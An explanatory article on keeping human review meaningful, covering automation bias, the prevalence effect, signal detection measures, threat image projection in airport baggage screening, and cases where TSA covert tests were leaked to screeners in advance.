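# Keeping human review meaningful in defensive systems: countermeasures against rubber-stamping and how they hold up under pressure

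## Why reviewers stop examining, and how to tell

In human review, a person approves, rejects or questions a proposal from a machine or another person before it takes effect. Airport baggage screening is a familiar example. An officer looks at an X-ray image of each bag and either lets the bag go or sends it to be searched by hand. The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) employs about 50,000 such officers, according to *ScreenADAPT*, a description of a system for training them. Very few of the bags they see are dangerous, and in 2018 they found a gun in roughly one in 200,000. An officer who never looked for guns would be right about nearly every bag, and could continue this way for months before anyone noticed.

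Rubber-stamping means approving a proposal without an examination that could have led to a different decision. An approval can be correct and still be a rubber stamp, as when a security officer passes a harmless bag without paying attention to its contents. A fast approval is not necessarily a rubber stamp, since an experienced officer may need only a few seconds to look closely enough to catch a gun. Rubber-stamping is hard to detect from outside because reviews usually end in approval whether or not the reviewer examined the proposal properly.

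### Rare threats, reliable machines and long queues

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. It comes partly from a change in judgement, since someone who has seen hundreds of harmless bags becomes less willing to call a doubtful shape a weapon, and partly from a less thorough search. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, a review of research on baggage search, reports that when targets are rare, people answer "no" faster and look directly at fewer of the objects in each image. The effect is distinct from the fading of attention over a long stint at the screen, though an officer can suffer from both.

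A reviewer who checks a machine's recommendations is also prone to automation bias, which means following the recommendation instead of examining the case independently. Even diligent reviewers may do this, because they feel unqualified to judge the data the machine works on or fear the consequences of overruling it if it later proves right. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), published by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, gives both reasons. The report's medical example is an experiment that Dratsch and colleagues published in *Radiology* in 2023. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside ratings that supposedly came from an AI system, some of which the researchers had deliberately made wrong. Experience reduced the effect of the wrong ratings but did not eliminate it. The least experienced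 readers rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong, compared with 82% and 46% for the most experienced.

More accurate machines can make the problem worse, because each correct recommendation is a reason to trust the next one. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, use the term "calibration debt" for a growing gap between how much people rely on a system and how much reliance independent evidence would justify. The gap widens with each day of satisfactory use, and severe failures may be too rare to close it. The paper presents this as a framework and reports no measurements of its own, but it fits with the prevalence effect. If a machine is right 99 times in 100, its errors are rare targets, and the reviewer has to find them after seeing a recommendation that implies there is no error.

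Time pressure discourages reviewers from objecting, largely because an objection creates more work than an approval. An officer who flags a bag, for example, triggers a hand search and slows the queue. The task load, meaning the number of items a reviewer must decide on per unit of time, also limits how much examination is possible. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave people with expertise in psychology or computer science 20 minutes to check an AI system's marks on 82 student answers, which leaves under 15 seconds for each. Many still tried to go through every test, and found this ineffective and frustrating. Others focused on borderline marks, or on the tests that were pleasant to grade. These were design workshops, and they did not measure how many errors were missed because of the haste. But whenever items arrive faster than reviewers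 can examine them properly, some will go through without proper examination.

### Hits, false alarms and the threshold between them

Describing a reviewer's performance takes at least two numbers. The hit rate is the share of threats, real or test, that the reviewer catches. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless items that the reviewer rejects. Signal detection theory uses both rates to distinguish sensitivity from response tendency, which the hit rate alone can't do. Sensitivity is how well the reviewer can tell threats from harmless items. Response tendency is how ready the reviewer is to say "threat", and it can change while sensitivity stays the same.

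Suppose that each bag leaves an officer with an impression of how suspicious it looks, and that the impression has a number. Harmless bags average 0 and bags with a threat average 2. Both kinds scatter around their averages in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The officer rejects every bag that scores above 1, and so catches 84% of the threats and rejects 16% of the harmless bags. After some quiet months she rejects only bags that score above 2. Her hit rate drops to 50% and her false alarm rate to about 2%. Yet she can tell the two kinds of bag apart exactly as well as before, since their averages still lie 2 apart. The usual measure of sensitivity, d′, recovers this from the two rates:

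d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations, so 84% becomes 1, 50% becomes 0, 16% becomes −1 and 2% becomes roughly −2. d′ is 2 both before the quiet months (1 − (−1)) and after them (0 − (−2)). The usual measure of response tendency, c, is minus half the sum of the two z values. It rises from 0 to 1, and a higher value means the reviewer is more reluctant to say "threat".

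Judged by total errors, the officer has improved. If 1% of bags contain a threat, her old threshold gives the wrong answer on about 16% of all bags, nearly always by stopping a harmless one. The threshold that produces the fewest errors is the score at which a bag is as likely to hold a threat as not. If p is the share of bags that hold a threat, that score in this example is 1 + ½ ln((1 − p)/p), which is 1 when half of the bags hold a threat and about 3.3 when 1% do. An officer who used a threshold of 3.3 would be wrong on fewer than 1% of bags but would catch about one threat in ten.

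The calculation treats a missed bomb and a needless bag search as equally bad, although every airport considers a missed bomb worse. But the officer deals with needless searches every day, in front of waiting passengers. Anything that makes false alarms worse for her raises her threshold for searching a bag even further.

### What the experiments found

In a laboratory experiment reported in *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers looked for tools among other objects in cluttered, partly transparent images that loosely imitated baggage X-rays. They could take as long as they liked over each image. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

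In simple tasks of this kind, people miss some targets because they press "no" out of habit, and they correct these errors if the experimenter allows it. But such haste does not seem to be the main cause of misses. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* (Peltier and Becker, 2017) describes seven remedies that Wolfe and colleagues tried, including forcing slower answers and having two people search together. The only one that raised the detection of rare targets was adding bursts of images in which targets were frequent and searchers learned after each answer whether it was right. The bursts also raised false alarms, as one would expect if they mostly lowered the threshold for reporting a target.

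Laboratory volunteers have little training and little at stake, so their results may not hold for professionals. Wolfe, Brunelli, Rubinstein and colleagues (2013), in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*, tested 125 new TSA officers as part of the final evaluation after their training. The officers searched simulated bags in five blocks. In the first three, at most 5% of the bags held a threat, and the officers got no feedback. In the fourth, half of the bags held a threat, and the officers got feedback on every answer. The fifth returned to rare threats. The officers detected threats better in the fourth block than in the first three. In the fifth, they still did better than in the first three and were more willing to say "threat".

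This is good evidence that training does not abolish the effect. It is weaker evidence for the remedy, because the fifth block came straight after the burst, so we can't tell whether the gain would have lasted a week. The fourth block also changed both the frequency of threats and the feedback, and newer work suggests that feedback matters a good deal. *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, a conference poster (Cox, 2026), reports that misses rose at low prevalence among 106 people who received feedback, while 98 people who received none showed no reliable effect. Working reviewers seldom learn right away that they have missed something, so if Cox's result carried over directly, many of them should not show the effect.

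Evidence that reviewers miss more targets when targets are rare comes from breast cancer screening. As in baggage screening, few cases contain a target. Wolfe (2016), in *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, gives a rate of three or four cancers for every 1,000 women screened in North America. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, added 100 old cases, 50 with cancer and 50 without, to the normal workload of 14 radiologists over nine months. The cases carried invented names, and none of the radiologists reported recognising one. Even with these additions, only about 1% of the mammograms showed cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the inserted cancers. Nine months after the last insertion, six of them read all 100 cases in a laboratory session, knowing it was a study, and missed 12% of the cancers. Half of the cases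 in that session showed cancer. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six readers.

Evans and colleagues acknowledge that the clinic and the laboratory differed in more than prevalence, which weakens the comparison. They point out that the radiologists should have been more motivated in the clinic, where the patients seemed real. The false alarm rates were 20% in the clinic and 27% in the laboratory, a difference too small to be statistically reliable. The published rates give a d′ of about 1.4 for the clinic and 1.8 for the laboratory, so a higher threshold may not fully explain the results. The radiologists may also have examined the images less well in the clinic. In either case, they missed cancers during their normal work that they and their colleagues were able to see.

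### Why approval rates prove nothing alone

To show that their reviewers are examining recommendations, organisations often report how many the reviewers approve or reject. This figure is easy to collect but nearly worthless on its own. Suppose a machine makes 1,000 recommendations and ten are wrong. A perfect reviewer rejects those ten and approves 99%, while a reviewer who approves everything without examining it approves 100%. To tell the two apart by their approval rates, an organisation would already need to know how often the machine errs, which is usually what the review was supposed to find out. Even then, a reviewer who rejects ten recommendations at random also approves 99%, and catches on average only 0.1 of the ten errors.

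The same caution applies to a high approval rate, which does not by itself show that reviewers have stopped examining cases. From 2017, police officers in Durham, England, used a system called HART that sorted suspects into low, moderate and high risk of reoffending. The officers made the final decision about custody or rehabilitation, and the EDPS cites their frequent agreement with HART as a case of automation bias. It may have been, but careful officers would also have agreed often if the scores were usually sound. Telling the two apart would require knowing what the officers did when the scores were wrong.

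An organisation can estimate a reviewer's hit rate, the share of bad items the reviewer catches, by mixing known-bad cases into the normal work and counting how many the reviewer rejects. Suppose a reviewer catches 30 out of 30. If the true hit rate is h, the chance of this is h³⁰, which is 5% for h = 0.905 and smaller for any lower h. The result therefore supports, at 95% confidence, a true hit rate of at least about 90%. A single miss in the 30 would lower the bound to about 85%. Supporting a hit rate of 99% takes roughly 300 cases without a miss.

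A test as small as the one in the hospital study can reveal something about a department but almost nothing about an individual radiologist. Each radiologist saw about eight of the inserted cases, of which about four would have been cancers, and catching all four would only support a hit rate of at least about 47%.

Known-bad cases can also mislead in ways that a larger sample doesn't fix. A reviewer who rejects everything catches 30 out of 30, so the organisation also needs to measure the false alarm rate, which is partly why Evans and colleagues included 50 healthy cases in their set. The reviewer must not be able to recognise the planted items, because otherwise the test only measures how they perform when they know they are being tested. The items must also resemble what the reviewer is there to catch. Wolfe describes an experiment in which radiologists searched chest scans for lung nodules,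 small pale spots that may be cancer, while several images in one scan also contained a picture of a gorilla. Only four of the 24 radiologists reported it. A reviewer can search an image carefully for one thing and rarely notice another, so a high hit rate on planted pistols is weak evidence that they would catch explosives.

### What the rules ask for

The EDPS defines meaningful human oversight as "active involvement that improves the quality of the decisions taken by the system", as opposed to a procedural formality or a symbolic gesture. Decisions must improve under this definition, so a signature on every case or a respectable rejection rate is not enough. In practice, an organisation can show that it meets the definition only if it knows the right answer to some cases.

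The definition also covers more than attention. Faas and colleagues take four conditions for an effective overseer from earlier work by Sterz and others: the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a problem, control over one's own conduct (which an exhausted reviewer lacks), and the motivation to do the job properly. Even an alert reviewer achieves nothing without the power to intervene. The EDPS notes that when the UK exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to set school grades in 2020, it had an external advisory group that could not alter how the algorithm worked in practice.

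Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop it. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 delays these duties, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives the new start dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in products.

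### Four kinds of countermeasure

Organisations that depended on reviewers tried to prevent rubber-stamping long before any such law. Some place test threats, which are harmless imitations of real ones, in a reviewer's ordinary work to see whether the reviewer catches them. Airports, for example, use software that inserts stored images of weapons into X-rays of passengers' bags. Other organisations cap how long a reviewer may work without a break or how many items one person must decide on. Some add deliberate friction, a step that slows approval or requires some thought, such as a warning the user must answer before going on. Others use mandated dissent, which gives a person or an office the duty to argue against the prevailing view or the request under review.

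Each of these has a plausible mechanism. Test threats, for instance, make targets less rare and can provide feedback, as did the bursts that worked in the laboratory. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) describes experiments in which scattering known targets with feedback through a search task reduced misses. But the benefit depended on how often the planted targets matched the type that people were missing, so it may not help much with threats that the organisation didn't think to plant.

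It is easier to find a countermeasure that has a plausible mechanism and does well in a first trial than one that keeps working. Reviewers learn what the test items look like, managers lengthen shifts when staff are short, and people click through a warning they have seen many times. This last problem is habituation, the weakening of a response to a signal that repeats without consequence. A countermeasure holds up if, after months or years of real load, it still leads reviewers to stop things they would otherwise have let through on an ordinary day with a queue of the usual length.

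## Threat image projection in airport baggage screening

Threat image projection (TIP) is software that inserts stored images of prohibited items into X-ray images of real bags and records whether the screener reacts to each one. Airports around the world use it, and many countries require it. Some programmes have run for more than 20 years, so TIP provides an unusually long record of how well test threats work in daily screening.

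### What happens to a test image

TIP draws on a library of stored X-ray images. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) describes a working system, using four years of records from a European airport. The airport had two types of X-ray machine, each with its own library of about 1,000 images. About 600 to 650 images in each library showed bombs, and the rest showed guns, knives and other items. Each item appeared from four angles, so a library held about 250 different objects.

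At a typical airport, between 1% and 4% of bags receive a test image. Here the rate was 2.9%. The software picks a bag and a threat at random and places the threat at a random position in the bag's X-ray. A screener who suspects a prohibited item presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether a test image was present. If it was, the screener has to inspect the X-ray again without it, since the real contents could also include a weapon. If not, staff search the bag by hand or check it for traces of explosive. Hofer and Schwaninger (2005) explain in *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance* that screeners who fail to react in time get a message that they have missed a test image.

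For checked baggage, the software can instead show screeners a complete stored image of a bag with a bomb already inside, because they often work out of sight of the passengers and their luggage. At a cabin checkpoint, the screener would notice that the bag on the belt did not match the image.

Airports and authorities often add up each screener's results over half a year. In the UK, a contractor centrally maintains the set of threat items, checks the finished images and sends the authorities a monthly summary, according to QinetiQ's *Aviation Security Performance Improvement Using Threat Image Projection (TIP)*. Under EU rules, a screener whose hit rate falls below a set minimum needs extra training. At many airports, the screener must also pass a test in reading X-ray images before returning to screening. Some airports reward or penalise screeners according to their scores.

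### Prevalence, feedback and measurement

TIP is supposed to show screeners threats more often, give them feedback and measure how well they detect threats. Evidence that it does one of these is not evidence that it does the others.

TIP makes threats less rare. US officers found a gun in roughly one bag in 200,000 in 2018, whereas a screener at the airport in Buser's study was shown a test threat in one bag in 34 (2.9%). But laboratory volunteers and new TSA officers missed more threats at rates in this range than when threats were common. If those results carry over to the checkpoint, TIP removes only part of the prevalence effect.

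Threat image projection also gives screeners feedback that the job otherwise lacks. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, argue that regular feedback motivates screeners and may improve their detection. Their evidence comes from general research on job design and from experiments on sleep loss and reaction times, not from checkpoints. The feedback also covers only the test images, so screeners get none when they miss a real item.

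Measurement is the purpose for which the evidence is best.

### How many test threats a fair score takes

A screener's hit rate depends partly on luck, because the test images vary in difficulty. One person may get a gun in a nearly empty tray and another a knife in a crowded suitcase. This luck evens out over enough images, and Buser and colleagues tried to find out how many are needed.

They treat each observed score X as the sum of a true score T and an error e. Reliability is then the share of the variation between screeners that reflects real differences between them:

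reliability = variance of T / (variance of T + variance of e)

At a reliability of 0.7, 30% of the variation in scores is noise. Textbooks on testing accept 0.7 for a first indication or for comparing groups. For decisions that affect an individual, such as compulsory retraining, they recommend at least 0.8 and ideally above 0.9.

The data covered 1,199,838 TIP events (each one test image shown to one screener) and 728 screeners, from July 2015 to June 2019. For each half-year, the researchers paired every screener's consecutive events, drew a number of pairs at random and split each pair between two groups. They then calculated each screener's hit rate in both groups and correlated the two rates across all screeners. If the scores were mostly luck, the correlation would be low. They repeated the draw 10,000 times and averaged the results.

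Reliability grew with the number of events just as a standard formula, the Spearman–Brown prediction, says it should. If a test has reliability r₁, a test k times as long has reliability

r₂ = k·r₁ / (1 + (k − 1)·r₁)

and solving for k gives

k = r₂(1 − r₁) / (r₁(1 − r₂)).

In the first half-year, 93 test threats per screener were enough for a reliability of 0.7. To reach 0.8, the airport needed to multiply that number by k = (0.8 × 0.3) / (0.7 × 0.2), or about 1.71, which gives about 159 per screener. For 0.9, k is about 3.86, which gives 359. The published figure is 357, probably because 93 is rounded. Dividing the number of test threats by 0.029 gives the number of bags screened.

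| Reliability | Events needed, first half-year | Bags screened | Screeners with too few events | Events needed, eighth half-year | Bags screened | Screeners with too few events |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 93 | 3,200 | 16% | 189 | 6,500 | 53% |
| 0.8 | 159 | 5,500 | 25% | 324 | 11,200 | 82% |
| 0.9 | 357 | 12,300 | 52% | 728 | 25,100 | 100% |

The number of test threats needed to tell screeners apart doubled in four years, because the real differences between screeners shrank as the average hit rate climbed to around 90%. Random error shrank only a little, so good screeners became harder to distinguish from very good ones. Staffing made the problem worse, because more screeners were spending part of their time on other duties or on machines outside the study and so saw fewer test images.

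By the last half-year, four in five screeners had seen too few test threats to meet the reliability standard that textbooks recommend when a score has consequences. Reliability describes how well scores rank screeners against each other, while a retraining rule compares each screener with a fixed minimum, so this shortfall doesn't show that the airport retrained the wrong people. The error in a single score matters more for such a rule. By binomial arithmetic, a screener with a true hit rate of 88% who sees 93 test threats will score between about 81% and 95% in 19 half-years out of 20. If the minimum lies in that range, chance will decide whether some screeners are retrained.

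A library that is too easy makes hit rates an unreliable measure of individual screeners from the start. Hofer and Schwaninger followed 333 cabin baggage screeners using the standard library of the time. After seven months, the correlation between hit rates on odd and even days was only 0.33, apparently because most screeners had reached the ceiling within weeks. Among 74 checked-baggage screeners using a harder library, the same correlation was 0.70 after one month and above 0.9 after six. Difficulty may not explain the whole gap, because the checked-baggage system also reduced the role of luck by always showing a given bomb in the same position in the same bag.

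### What a hit rate leaves out

A screener can achieve a high hit rate by being good at spotting threats or by being ready to reject almost anything. Hofer and Schwaninger found that the rate at which cabin screeners raised an alarm with no test image present ranged from 0% to 19%. Cabin systems cannot easily correct for this difference. At Buser's airport, the software recorded only the total number of rejected images that contained no test image, and many of those rejections were for oversized liquids or electronics left in the bag, which are not false alarms.

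Even with a false alarm rate, the usual measure of sensitivity, d′, can mislead. Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger (2019), in *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, had 31 screeners inspect images under normal instructions and under instructions to reject more readily. A pure measure of sensitivity should have stayed the same, but d′ fell. It assumes that suspicion varies as much among harmless bags as among bags with threats. In practice it seems to vary more among threats, perhaps because some are obvious and others nearly invisible. Sterchi and colleagues recommend also calculating a measure that allows for this:

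dₐ = √(2 / (1 + s²)) × [z(hit rate) − s·z(false alarm rate)]

Here, s is the spread for harmless bags divided by the spread for threats, and a value of 0.6 fitted their first experiment. Suppose a screener catches 80% of test threats and rejects 2% of harmless bags. With s at 0.6, she could raise her hit rate to 93% by becoming suspicious enough to reject 15% of harmless bags. Her dₐ would stay at 2.5, while her d′ would fall from 2.9 to 2.5. A TIP report that shows only hit rates would make her appear to have improved greatly.

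### Scores against covert tests

Buser and colleagues also checked whether TIP scores predict how well screeners detect physical objects. The airport regularly ran covert tests, in which a person tries to carry a real or dummy prohibited item through a checkpoint. The researchers compared the results of about 1,190 such tests, on some 470 screeners, with each screener's TIP hit rate in the six months before and after the test. They counted only tests in which the item was in the baggage.

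Each standard deviation increase in a screener's TIP hit rate multiplied the odds of finding the item by about 1.5, after adjusting for item type, test difficulty, checkpoint and machine. On average, screeners found 79% of the items. Starting from that average, a screener with a TIP hit rate one standard deviation higher would find about 85%, and a screener with a rate one standard deviation lower would find about 72%. Test difficulty had a much larger effect, as the odds of success in the hardest tests were about an eighth of those in the easiest.

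Earlier evidence linking TIP scores to covert-test results was mixed. Mitroff and colleagues found a correlation of 0.31 in one set of data and none in another. The new sample is large and shows a clear association, so a security manager can reasonably use TIP scores to find weaker screeners. But the scores are a poor guide to how many real weapons get through, because screeners caught a larger share of the TIP images than of the covert items.

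### Images that look artificial

That gap may exist partly because screeners can tell that some test images are fake. *Airport security contradictions* (Bassetti, 2018) draws on two years of fieldwork among security staff at an Italian airport. According to Riz à Porta and colleagues, Bassetti found that screeners recognised some test images because they looked artificial. If screeners learn to look for flaws in the projection, their scores will rise, but their detection of real threats, which have no such flaws, may get worse.

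Riz à Porta and colleagues measured how common the flaws are. They had 51 screeners rate 600 test images from 14 machines at a European airport. In a placement artefact, the threat appears to pass through another object, such as the heel of a shoe. In an alignment artefact, the threat lies at an odd angle to everything around it. The screeners saw placement artefacts in 17% of the images, alignment artefacts in 15%, and at least one of the two in 24%. They also judged 26% of the images to show an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun on top of a small purse, where no attacker would put it. In all, 34% had an artefact, an unrealistic scenario or both.

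Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) used the same 600 images in a later experiment. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, they write that artefacts occur in about every sixth image, but this is the share for each of the two types of artefact separately. The share with at least one type is still 24%, and the share that screeners found unrealistic for any reason is still about a third.

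In the later experiment, 83 other screeners searched these images, mixed with harmless ones, in a simulated task. Placement artefacts made no measurable difference to detection, perhaps because a screener has to pick out the threat as a separate object before noticing that it cuts through a shoe. Alignment artefacts made a threat about 6.5 percentage points less likely to be missed, which makes sense because screeners notice an object at an odd angle early. About one image in six had an alignment artefact, so the researchers estimate that removing them all would raise the airport's miss rate from 11.7% to 12.8%.

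They conclude that screeners mostly search for threats, not artefacts. One of their arguments is that screeners who relied on alignment artefacts alone would find only a sixth of the test images, while the airport's screeners found 88%. This rules out only the possibility that screeners rely entirely on alignment artefacts. The estimate of about one percentage point is better evidence, but it covers only flaws that screeners could consciously describe and depends on the assumptions of a statistical model.

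Easy bags distort the scores more than artefacts do. When the researchers left out images in which the threat lay in uncluttered baggage, the detection rate dropped by about 10 percentage points. Someone smuggling a bomb would presumably choose a cluttered bag. The drop is also about the right size to explain why screeners score near 90% on test images but only 79% in covert tests. However, the two results come from different data, and the match may be a coincidence.

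Airports could address both artefacts and easy bags by placing more of their test images in well-filled bags, provided the software can estimate how complex a bag is. In the 2022 ratings, 65% of the threats projected onto loose items in a tray looked unrealistic in some way, compared with 8% of those projected into a bag or suitcase. Among images of at least medium complexity, only 6% contained artefacts. The researchers advise against excluding trays from testing completely, because screeners might then stop looking at them carefully.

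### Stale libraries and the safe-bag assumption

Hit rates at the airport Buser studied rose for four years, but it is unclear how much of the rise reflects better threat detection. Screeners may have improved through experience and training, or the airport may have selected better people. Screeners may also have learned to recognize the images in the library. The airport reported replacing at least 10% of its images each year, so up to two-thirds of the original images could still have been in use after four years.

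The average screener saw 345 test threats in half a year, drawn from two libraries with some 2,000 images in total. At that rate, a screener would see any one image about once every three years, and any one object, from some angle, once or a few times a year. That seems too seldom for screeners to memorise individual images, but it is often enough for them to learn what the bombs in these libraries tend to look like. Screeners who discuss the images with each other could learn faster. Familiarity does matter in this task, and to make a harder version of their experiment, Sterchi and colleagues used weapons that the screeners had not seen in training.

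An airport could separate skill from familiarity by comparing hit rates on newly added images with hit rates on old ones of similar difficulty. Buser and colleagues could not make this comparison with their data. They recommend that airports watch the average hit rate and, when it approaches 90%, replace more images, starting with those screeners almost always catch. This would also help make the scores reliable again. Airports can also make scores more reliable by lengthening the scoring period or inserting more test images. But a longer period lets a weak screener work longer before anyone notices, and each additional test image a screener catches means inspecting one more bag twice.

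Another weakness follows from TIP's success in making threats common. Buser and colleagues, drawing on earlier work by Schwaninger, warn that a screener who has met threats only as test images may assume that a bag is safe once the system reports that no test image is present. The assumption is nearly always right. At an insertion rate of 2.9%, and with guns as rare as US officers found them in 2018, a screener would meet about 5,800 test threats for every real gun. But the message means only that the suspicious object did not come from the test library, so it could be real. The rule that such a bag goes to a further search gives some protection, if staff search as though they might find something. Buser and colleagues also recommend frequent covert tests, which teach screeners that a threat may still be present after the message appears. TIP cannot replace these tests, since it covers only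 the reading of X-ray images, not hand searches or pat-downs.

### The missing comparison

Riz à Porta and colleagues argue that TIP still serves its purpose, because about two-thirds of the images look realistic and the scores distinguish better screeners from worse ones. Buser and colleagues suggest using it outside airports as well. Their case for TIP as a measurement tool is good, but it comes mainly from one circle of researchers. Schwaninger is an author of nearly all the airport studies described here.

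None of these studies shows that TIP itself improves detection of real threats. Buser and colleagues had no group without TIP, so their finding that good TIP scores go with good covert-test results would look the same if the test images had no effect on vigilance. The belief that TIP improves detection rests on laboratory experiments, such as those with bursts of frequent targets and those with scattered known targets, and on general research about feedback.

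A direct trial would switch TIP off at some checkpoints, chosen at random, and compare covert-test results. It would need about 1,100 covert tests in each group to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a rise in the hit rate from 75% to 80%. The total, about 2,200, is nearly twice the number Buser's airport contributed in four years. Several airports could run the trial together, but a regulator that requires TIP would have to let them suspend it.

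### When a machine marks the bag first

Many newer X-ray machines automatically search for explosives and draw a red frame around anything suspicious. Good systems that view the bag from several angles mark 75% to 90% of bombs and 6% to 20% of harmless bags. Developers are extending automatic detection to other weapons. CASRA's *Report on Commercial AI Systems* (2023) is part of a Swiss project that tests AI systems for finding prohibited items in general. Buser's four years of data come from machines without automatic explosives detection, so the findings on reliability and validity may not apply to checkpoints where screeners see red frames.

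Experienced screeners are somewhat selective about which marks they follow. Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues (2019), in *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage*, gave half of 30 certified screeners an aid that marked possible guns and knives. Those who used it followed 76% of its alarms, close to the aid's 75% reliability, and 96% of its all-clears. Their sensitivity was almost the same as that of screeners without it (a d′ of 2.33 against 2.29), but they were more willing to reject bags. Trusting the all-clears did no harm because this aid never missed a weapon, but real machines do miss some.

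Screeners learn to ignore the machine's marks when false alarms are frequent. *Automation reliability, human–machine system performance, and operator compliance* (Hügli, Merks and Schwaninger, 2020) reports a simulation with 122 screeners. When the machine marked 20% of harmless bags and only three alarms in ten were correct, screeners ignored about half of the correct alarms on difficult targets. At a real checkpoint, a far smaller share of alarms is correct. If one bag in a million holds a bomb, a machine that marks 80% of bombs and 5% of harmless bags will raise about 62,500 false alarms for each correct one. Test images could make the marks more believable. If bombs were projected into nearly 2% of bags, and marks were placed on the 80% of them that the machine would find, more than a fifth of all marks would be correct from the screener's point of view.

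Screeners can also rely too much on the absence of a mark. Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger (2022), in *Benefits of Decision Support Systems in Relation to Task Difficulty*, tested 100 screeners on weapons hidden inside laptops and other electrical devices. The screeners used a machine that marked 75% of the bombs, and they missed most of the bombs it did not mark. The researchers attribute this to over-reliance, but bombs built into electronics are hard to see, so some of the misses would probably have happened without the machine.

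Screeners did much better at finding unmarked bombs in a newer experiment, reported in *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems* (Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues, 2025). The machine marked 48 of 64 bombs, and the screeners caught 90% to 93% of all 64. Even if they caught every marked bomb, they found at least 60% of the 16 unmarked ones. The bombs in this experiment were not all hidden inside electronics, and trained screeners are good at recognising wires and detonators. The two results suggest that reviewers correct a machine's misses when they can judge the image themselves, and otherwise defer to it.

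The 2025 experiment also showed that a mark in the wrong place can lead screeners to miss a threat elsewhere in the bag. In some images, the machine framed a harmless object when the bag also contained a gun or knife. Screeners who worked with these misplaced marks had a knife detection rate about 8 percentage points lower than those whose machine made errors only on harmless bags. They often recognised that the mark was wrong, but some may then have stopped searching. Threats made up 24% of the images in the experiment, and Huegli and colleagues expect the harm to be greater at a checkpoint, where threats are much rarer.

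These findings imply, though the researchers do not say so, that test images should include bombs the machine fails to mark. If the library contained only bombs that the machine would mark, a screener who rejected every marked bag and passed every other bag without examination would score 100%. If 80% of the bombs were marked, a realistic proportion, the same screener would score 80% on bombs, which might still satisfy the airport. Only a separate hit rate for unmarked threats, some of them in bags with a misplaced mark, would expose the rubber-stamping. Collecting enough results for that rate would take time. If about 60% of a screener's 345 test threats in half a year were bombs, and a fifth of those were unmarked, the airport would have about 40 results per screener, fewer than half of the 93 that Buser's airport needed for even a modest reliability.

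Airports could also stop asking screeners to judge the marks. Hättenschwiler, Sterchi and colleagues (2018), in *Automation in airport security X-ray screening of cabin baggage*, suggested that airports consider sending every marked bag straight to a further search, and both Huegli studies recommend it. At a false alarm rate of 5%, staff would search one in 20 harmless bags, which is manageable without extra staff according to the 2025 paper. Screeners would still have to look for guns, knives and any bombs that the machine had missed. A test bomb framed in red would then measure only whether the screener follows the rule, so the airport would need test threats that the machine does not mark.

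## Covert tests at US airports: when an organisation tests itself

Covert tests, in which someone tries to carry a prohibited item through a checkpoint, can expose careless pat-downs and bag searches as well as items missed on X-ray images. Local TSA staff run these tests at their own airports, and TSA headquarters sends out undercover teams. The Office of Inspector General at TSA's parent department, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS OIG), also tests airports, independently of TSA.

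By law, a screener who misses the test item must complete remedial training before returning to that task, so a failed test takes someone away from a checkpoint where passengers may already be queuing. The results also reflect on managers and on any contractor that supplies the screeners. In 2004 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, had little data besides these results for comparing private screeners with federal ones.

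### Warnings at San Francisco and Jackson

San Francisco's airport was one of five where private companies did the screening as a trial. On 6 February 2003 a security breach there forced the evacuation of the largest terminal and disrupted more than 40 flights, at an estimated cost of $800,000. Later that month, journalists ran unauthorised tests at the checkpoints. TSA's deputy director at the airport then had staff of the contractor, Covenant Aviation Security, alert checkpoint supervisors from the screening control centre whenever official covert testing began.

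According to DHS OIG's *Review of Allegations Regarding San Francisco International Airport* (2006), between August 2003 and May 2004 the centre's staff followed testers through the airport on foot and on surveillance cameras, and broadcast the testers' descriptions and locations to the checkpoints. TSA's managers at the airport said they wanted the centre to be able to react quickly to a breach, and denied telling anyone to broadcast descriptions. Covenant's staff provided evidence that a member of TSA's management had given the order verbally.

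The broadcasts stopped when an employee in the control centre refused to make them and urged Covenant's management to intervene. Until January 2005, supervisors still heard when testing had started, so TSA's own tests in August and September 2004 were not fully covert either.

A TSA undercover team tested the airport at Jackson, Mississippi, on 12 February 2004, after testing two smaller airports nearby, Hattiesburg and Meridian, on the previous two days. In DHS OIG's *TSA's Management of Aviation Security Activities at Jackson-Evers International and Other Selected Airports* (2008), screeners recalled that supervisors had briefed them that morning and passed on warnings from management. Some warnings only reminded staff to be vigilant because the "red team" was in the area. Others gave the hours to watch, the likely sex of the testers or the kind of device to expect. Screeners also recalled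 managers watching both checkpoints just before the tests began, which several found unusual. The screeners passed every test at the passenger checkpoints.

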